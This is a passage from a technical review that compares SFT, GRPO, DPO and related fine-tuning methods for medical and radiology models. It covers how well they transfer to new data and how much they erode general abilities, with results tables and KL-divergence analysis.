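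The outcome depended on the fine-tuning that came before GRPO. Tang and colleagues compared ordinary SFT with dynamic fine-tuning, which gives less weight to tokens that the model finds improbable, and with their own method, balanced fine-tuning. Balanced fine-tuning weights each token by its probability divided by the average probability of the tokens around it, with a maximum weight of 1. A token with a probability of 0.10 gets a weight of about 0.11 in an easy passage with an average of 0.87, but 0.50 in a hard passage with an average of 0.20. The method also gives more weight to examples that contain a hard passage. Tang and colleagues argue that hard passages in biomedical text often contain rare names and mechanisms that are worth learning.

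| First stage | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 0.490 | 0.420 |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.562 | 0.486 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 0.696 | 0.736 |

GRPO lowered accuracy on all five cell lines when it followed ordinary SFT. The best of nine combinations of learning rate and β raised the average to 0.517, still below the score before GRPO. When GRPO followed balanced fine-tuning instead, it raised accuracy on all five.

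A change in labelling convention probably did not cause the decline, because the task and its three possible answers stayed the same. A lack of correct answers to reinforce is also an unlikely cause, since the SFT model was already right more than half the time. Tang and colleagues warn that the decline does not prove that training collapsed or that the model lost knowledge. They do not report accuracy on new cases from the 45 training lines, which would show whether GRPO had failed to transfer or had made the model worse everywhere.

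Related studies are more favourable. In *PertMind* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning matched or slightly exceeded a system based on Google's Gemini on five unseen cell lines from the same benchmark. In *PertReason* (2026), GRPO beat SFT on nine of ten test sets and lost little accuracy in unfamiliar settings. On one test set, however, SFT on the outcomes alone scored 0.554 and GRPO scored 0.537. GRPO can therefore transfer to new cell lines, but the starting model seems to matter a lot.

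### What a fair test would need

A score on outside data is hard to interpret without a comparison. In *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition on chest X-rays, every method did better on images from the NIH than on test images from the main training source. The two sets also differed in how common each finding was, in the mix of cases and in the resolution and angle of the images, so the organisers did not conclude that outside data are easier. A fair test of GRPO should therefore compare the untuned model, the SFT model and the GRPO model on the same outside images. It should also include a model given extra SFT on the GRPO cases, to separate the effect of the method from that of the additional data.

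Researchers would have to vary the hospital and the labelling convention separately to find out whether a reward has taught a model the convention. Radiologists could label images from two hospitals under both conventions, which would give four scores for each model. If GRPO lowered the scores under the unfamiliar convention at both hospitals, the convention would be the likely cause. If it lowered the scores at the second hospital under both conventions, the model would more likely have learned something specific to the first hospital's images or patients. Tests on more collections, such as the four used for the CT model in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), cover a wider range of data but do not by themselves separate these causes.

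*What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) recommends splitting the data by patient and checking whether a model's internal representations reveal which collection an image came from, since the model could use the source as a shortcut.

The test sets also need enough positive cases. Even with 100 images that show a finding, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of them a model detects can extend about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. If 2 per cent of X-rays show the finding, a random sample would need about 5,000 X-rays to include 100 that show it, roughly ten times as many as Berger and colleagues had from either institution.

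## Whether general abilities survive domain training

A model can do well on another hospital's data and still have become worse at arithmetic, translation or following instructions. In *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), SFT on medical data raised the medical accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 35 to 45 per cent but lowered its score on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 92 to 36 per cent. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT lowered scores on general tests by an average of 33 points.

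Many researchers now think that on-policy reinforcement learning, including GRPO, causes much less forgetting than SFT. The experiments that support this view show a large gap between the two. But researchers disagree about what causes the gap, and recent work suggests that more careful SFT can remove much of it.

### New rules for a familiar task

The slogan that reinforcement learning generalises while SFT memorises comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which also includes the navigation experiment described in the first section. The study's other task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the shifted test, where the prompt explained the new rule.

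The researchers first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with some SFT. They then continued from that checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each.

| Task (all with images) | Change in the test | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | New values for face cards | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Card game | Red suits instead of black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
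| Navigation | Left and right instead of compass directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Navigation | Other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Every score rose after PPO and fell after SFT. But these tests are variations of the task on which the model was trained, so they provide little evidence about its other abilities. The training also differed from ordinary GRPO, because the model received feedback from a checker on what was wrong with its answer and could then try again. In the text version of the game, reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new card rule by 6.0 points when the model had up to ten attempts, but by only 0.5 points when it had one.

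PPO also failed when the model had no SFT, because its answers were too unstructured to earn rewards. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old card rule, and PPO could not restore its performance under the new one. Clinical projects that run GRPO after a long SFT stage could face the same problem.

### Tests of unrelated abilities

Two later studies measured forgetting directly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

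GRPO left the older abilities almost unchanged as the new one improved, even without a KL penalty. With SFT, progress on the new task came with clear losses elsewhere, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses. The SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so SFT also trained the model towards other models' writing styles.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with larger models. They trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The loss in the table is the average fall in score across the other two tasks, competition mathematics, and two safety tests. A negative loss means a slight improvement.

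| Model | New task | SFT: gain, loss | GRPO: gain, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 29.2, −0.3 |

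Before training on Countdown, Llama won 41.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 in a test of ordinary conversation. It won 42.0 per cent after GRPO and none after SFT.

A model that scores zero may still have an ability but have stopped using it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored lost behaviour. But SFT seems to change more than the form of the answers. Shenfeld and colleagues compared their trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the original model. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after GRPO and 0.56 after SFT.

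### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained policy π, averaged over prompts *x* from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

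Surprisingly, this works even though the formula contains no data from the older tasks. Not needing that data is convenient, because nobody can list everything a language model could do before training.

To study the relation closely, they trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognised the clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many policies could achieve a perfect score. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent.

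The researchers also tested whether the distance causes the forgetting. For each picture, they calculated the correct labels that would move the network least, then ran SFT on those labels. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another experiment, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning. The answers a model learns to give therefore seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

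Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a similar pattern. They trained models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on GSM8K. Safety and helpfulness both fell as the KL divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at a divergence of about 0.3 per token. Larger models lost less, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found that the trade-off from SFT did not improve between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

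Chen and colleagues doubt that the relation between KL divergence and forgetting is so regular. In 18 runs with small models, the correlation was only 0.52. That figure may understate the relation because it pools three tasks with very different scales. Divergences after SFT were around 800 or more on Countdown and at most 61 on the other two tasks. Within each task, GRPO always produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

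A larger KL divergence does not reliably mean more forgetting when two kinds of SFT are compared, one using a larger model's answers and the other using the starting model's own correct answers. In four of six comparisons, the version with the larger divergence caused less forgetting. On general knowledge, for example, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 and 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2. KL divergence therefore separates GRPO from SFT well in these experiments but does not measure forgetting precisely.

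### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose any even digit counts as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit. For one such picture, the starting network gives "4" a probability of 0.50, "8" 0.29 and "0" 0.01, and divides the remaining 0.20 among odd digits. A simple version of reinforcement learning would remove the odd digits and rescale the rest to about 0.63, 0.36 and 0.01. SFT with the label "0" for every even digit would move all the probability to "0", which the starting network hardly ever gave. Both policies are always right, but the SFT policy is much further from the starting network.

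A short calculation shows that no perfect policy is closer than the rescaled one. Let *S* be the set of right answers, *p* the starting distribution and *q* any distribution that contains only right answers. Then:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the first is zero only if *q* is the rescaled distribution *p*(·|*S*). In the example, the smallest possible divergence is −log 0.8, or 0.22. The policy that always answers "0" has a divergence of −log 0.01, or 4.6.

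Shenfeld and colleagues extended this to a whole training run and proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 and 0 converges to the perfect policy closest to the starting model. Real neural networks do not generally meet those conditions. The proof also uses the divergence from the trained policy to the starting model, the reverse of the direction that best predicted forgetting. This makes little difference in the digit experiment, where the reversed divergence still explained 93 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

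Chen and colleagues' results from SFT on the starting model's own correct answers are harder to reconcile with this account. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general knowledge this way, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. On this account, the training should have done little harm, because those answers are samples from the closest perfect policy. When they instead generated new answers at the start of each pass over the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT.

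A nearby target is therefore not enough if the training data stay fixed, possibly because repeated updates on a few stored answers per prompt push the policy past the target, towards the exact wording of those answers. With fresh answers, the data change along with the policy.

Chen and colleagues tested two other explanations for why GRPO causes little forgetting. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that uses rewards without comparing them within a group as GRPO does, usually learned less than GRPO but also caused little forgetting. The researchers conclude that GRPO resists forgetting mainly because it trains on on-policy data.

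### One peak or several

This conclusion seems to conflict with a common view of the two objectives, which implies that reinforcement learning, rather than SFT, should lose old abilities. If π\* is the ideal policy, SFT on its answers minimises KL(π\*‖π), which becomes large when π gives too little probability to an answer that π\* often gives. SFT should therefore spread probability over all the answers π\* gives. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π\*), which becomes large when π gives answers that π\* would rarely give. A policy can keep this divergence low by concentrating on one group of good answers and leaving out the others, which is called mode-seeking.

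Chen and colleagues examined the puzzle with bell curves in place of language models. The ideal policy had two peaks, a large one for old knowledge and a smaller one for the new task. They first gave the trained policy a single peak, located at the old knowledge, which had to move for the policy to learn the new task. The results matched the usual view. Once the policies had learned the new task equally well, the one trained with the SFT objective had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak, and the one trained with the reinforcement learning objective had lost 0.70.

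Chen and colleagues then started the policy with two peaks, one at the old knowledge and a spare some distance from the new task. The reinforcement learning objective moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one almost untouched. The SFT objective also took probability from the old peak, reducing overlap with it by 0.12. They argue that language models are more like this two-peak policy, because they can already do many different things.

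The simulation illustrates the effect but does not prove it. SFT received samples only from the new task, as is normal in a clinical project, so nothing in its training data favoured keeping old knowledge. The SFT run that forgot also used a learning rate of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for the reinforcement learning run. At 0.01, SFT did not reach the new task in time, and the researchers tried no values in between. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was further from the spare peak, which could matter for fields where a general model has little knowledge.

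### Where DPO stands

DPO makes bad answers less likely, as GRPO does, but learns from fixed data, as SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which feature matters by comparing four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of the answers | Learns from right answers only | Also makes wrong answers less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
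| A fixed set | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the policy and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, also trains on wrong answers. It behaved much like SFT, so learning from wrong answers did not protect the older abilities. The test covered one task and one small model, and another model had written SimPO's rejected answers.

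The experiment did not include DPO itself, but the formulas suggest that its reference model would change little. The SimPO loss in this test and the DPO loss are:

$$\text{SimPO: } -\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)] - c\big), \qquad c = \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

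For any given pair, *c* is a fixed number. Both losses therefore push the policy in the same direction, and the reference model affects only the size of the updates and when they fade. Given the same pairs, there is little reason to expect DPO to protect unrelated abilities much better than SimPO does. The source of the pairs could matter more. Using fresh answers in every pass reduced forgetting in SFT, so regularly resampling pairs from the current policy might do the same for DPO, but none of these experiments tested that.

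Direct measurements of DPO's effect on general abilities are inconsistent. In the studies of statistics models and hospital-record agents, DPO raised scores on general benchmarks for some models and lowered them for others. Both studies applied DPO after SFT had changed the model, and neither used more than two such benchmarks.

### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

How much more forgetting SFT causes than GRPO depends on SFT's settings. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* compares the two methods by training Qwen2.5-VL to classify small images with different learning rates and training times. GRPO caused minimal forgetting throughout, while SFT's effect varied widely, and its high learning rates improved classification but badly damaged performance in other areas. In a second test, on spatial reasoning with Qwen2-VL, SFT also seemed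 to damage the part of the model that processes images. After retraining, that part still performed worse than the original, while the GRPO model's performed about as well as the original.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) challenge the idea that SFT must cause forgetting because its data are off-policy. They repeated an experiment in which SFT on general knowledge had lowered Llama 3.1 8B's performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model learned as much from SFT as from GRPO, with essentially no forgetting. On a tool-use task, a gentler setting reduced accuracy on the new task by 1.03 points, equivalent to one of the 97 test questions, but preserved 9.27 points more of the older abilities.

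A model was also trained on chemistry and then on tool use. The usual SFT settings gave 64 per cent accuracy on tool use but erased much of what the model had learned about chemistry. With gentler settings in the second stage, it kept both skills. A hospital that adds tasks to the same model in sequence would face the same choice of settings.

The earlier studies missed this because developers usually choose the settings that give the best score on the new task, and gaining the last few points can cause large losses in other abilities. Joshi and colleagues added the gain on the new task to the change in general abilities and chose the settings with the highest total. By that standard, SFT was competitive with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer, and a copy of the model that is given the correct answer guides it token by token.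 SDFT tolerated a wider range of settings, but it also caused a lot of forgetting when the researchers chose the settings only for the new task.

Earlier attempts to tune SFT were less successful. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes over the data. Shenfeld and colleagues varied many settings, but their lowest learning rate for the language models was 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues tested only a few tasks and made a direct comparison with GRPO on only one, so it is too early to say that tuning always closes the gap.

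There is also some evidence from medical text. *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train GPT-2, a small older model, on medical abstracts. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. At a learning rate of 0.001, perplexity on medical text fell by 7.4 per cent, but accuracy on easy science questions also fell, by 1.2 points. Raising the rate tenfold improved medical perplexity by only another 0.3 points and increased the drop in science accuracy to 4.7 points.

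On-policy training does not protect every ability equally. *Finetuning with Sampling* also tested on-policy self-distillation on the medical data, along with a method of its own that changes SFT by means of sampling:

| Training | Medical | General knowledge (MMLU) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 68.7% | 73.4% | 91.8% |
| SFT | 44.8% | 61.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% |
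| On-policy self-distillation | 46.6% | 55.3% | 62.5% | 74.2% |
| Sampling SFT | 45.8% | 52.3% | 61.2% | 83.3% |

The on-policy method preserved much more mathematical ability than SFT did but lost more general knowledge, so testing only one of the two would have given a misleading comparison. The study did not include GRPO in this comparison.

### Skipping the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, offer another explanation, which is that the two methods learn from different examples. SFT trains on every example, while GRPO effectively skips the hardest ones because it gets no training signal from a prompt when all the sampled answers are wrong.

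To test this, they had a model answer each training question eight times. They called a question easy if the model was right every time, hard if it was wrong every time, and medium otherwise. They then ran SFT separately on each group, using the same number of examples. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.4 points on artistic pictures of the same kinds of object. Hard examples raised accuracy on photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic pictures by 14.1 points. SFT without the hard examples also generalised better than GRPO on the full data.

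These tests measure transfer within a task, not unrelated abilities. Filtering out questions that the model always gets wrong may also work less well for medicine than for photographs, because those questions may contain facts that the field requires, such as a billing code the model has never learned. Removing them would make SFT safer but leave out much of what it is needed to teach. Developers could instead keep the questions and use a lower learning rate, though Lu and colleagues did not test that combination.

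### Reasoning about radiology reports

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, describe an example of forgetting and partial recovery in a clinical task. They trained three small models to read chest X-ray reports, list the findings from a set of 13 and explain each one. They used SFT and then GRPO on the same 2,000 reports, which GPT-4o had labelled. The main test compared the models' findings with radiologists' labels for reports from three collections.

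SFT improved classification in all nine combinations of model and collection, and GRPO improved it further in eight. On a larger test set labelled by GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-3B's micro-F1 score rose from 0.43 to 0.64 with SFT and to 0.71 with GRPO. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.45 to 0.81 with SFT, and GRPO left it almost unchanged at 0.80.

After SFT, Llama stopped explaining its answers and only repeated the list of findings. Wei and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but SFT had trained the model to omit its reasoning, because the reasoning field was empty in every example. GRPO partly restored the explanations because 20 per cent of its reward was for format, which an answer lost if its reasoning was empty or merely repeated the findings. The other 80 per cent was for accuracy.

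Two radiologists, both co-authors of the study, compared the explanations for 50 reports without knowing which version had produced them:

| | Preferred SFT and GRPO | Preferred SFT only | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 30 | 17 | 3 |
| Second radiologist | 18 | 11 | 21 |

Both leaned towards GRPO, but a simple test that ignores ties gives p-values of about 0.08 and 0.27, so chance could explain either result. When both had a preference, they agreed in 20 of 29 cases. Each trained model produced five answers per report, and the original, untrained model combined their reasoning into one text, so the explanations were only partly the trained models' work.

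A simpler remedy was to follow the first SFT stage with further SFT on 200 reports with reasoning written by GPT-4o. This produced stronger reasoning than GRPO did, although GRPO generally led to more accurate classification of the findings. Developers who want a model to keep explaining its answers should therefore include explanations in the SFT data from the start.

### What clinical studies leave unmeasured

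Wei and colleagues measured only classification and reasoning on X-ray reports, so their results do not show whether the models kept their other abilities. Most of the clinical studies of DPO and GRPO discussed so far have the same limitation. Exceptions include the studies of hospital-record agents and S-GRPO, which also ran general tests.

Claims about general abilities sometimes rest only on medical results. *Med-U1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning alone gave higher and steadier accuracy on medical calculations than SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and suggests that SFT may interfere with general reasoning. These results cannot show whether SFT weakened general reasoning or only gave reinforcement learning a poor starting point for medical calculations.

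Measuring the loss of general abilities would add little work to a clinical study, since Joshi and colleagues found that a small sample of general questions was enough to choose good settings. For a hospital, the sample should test safety and instruction following as well as knowledge and mathematics, because a model can lose one of these abilities and keep the others.
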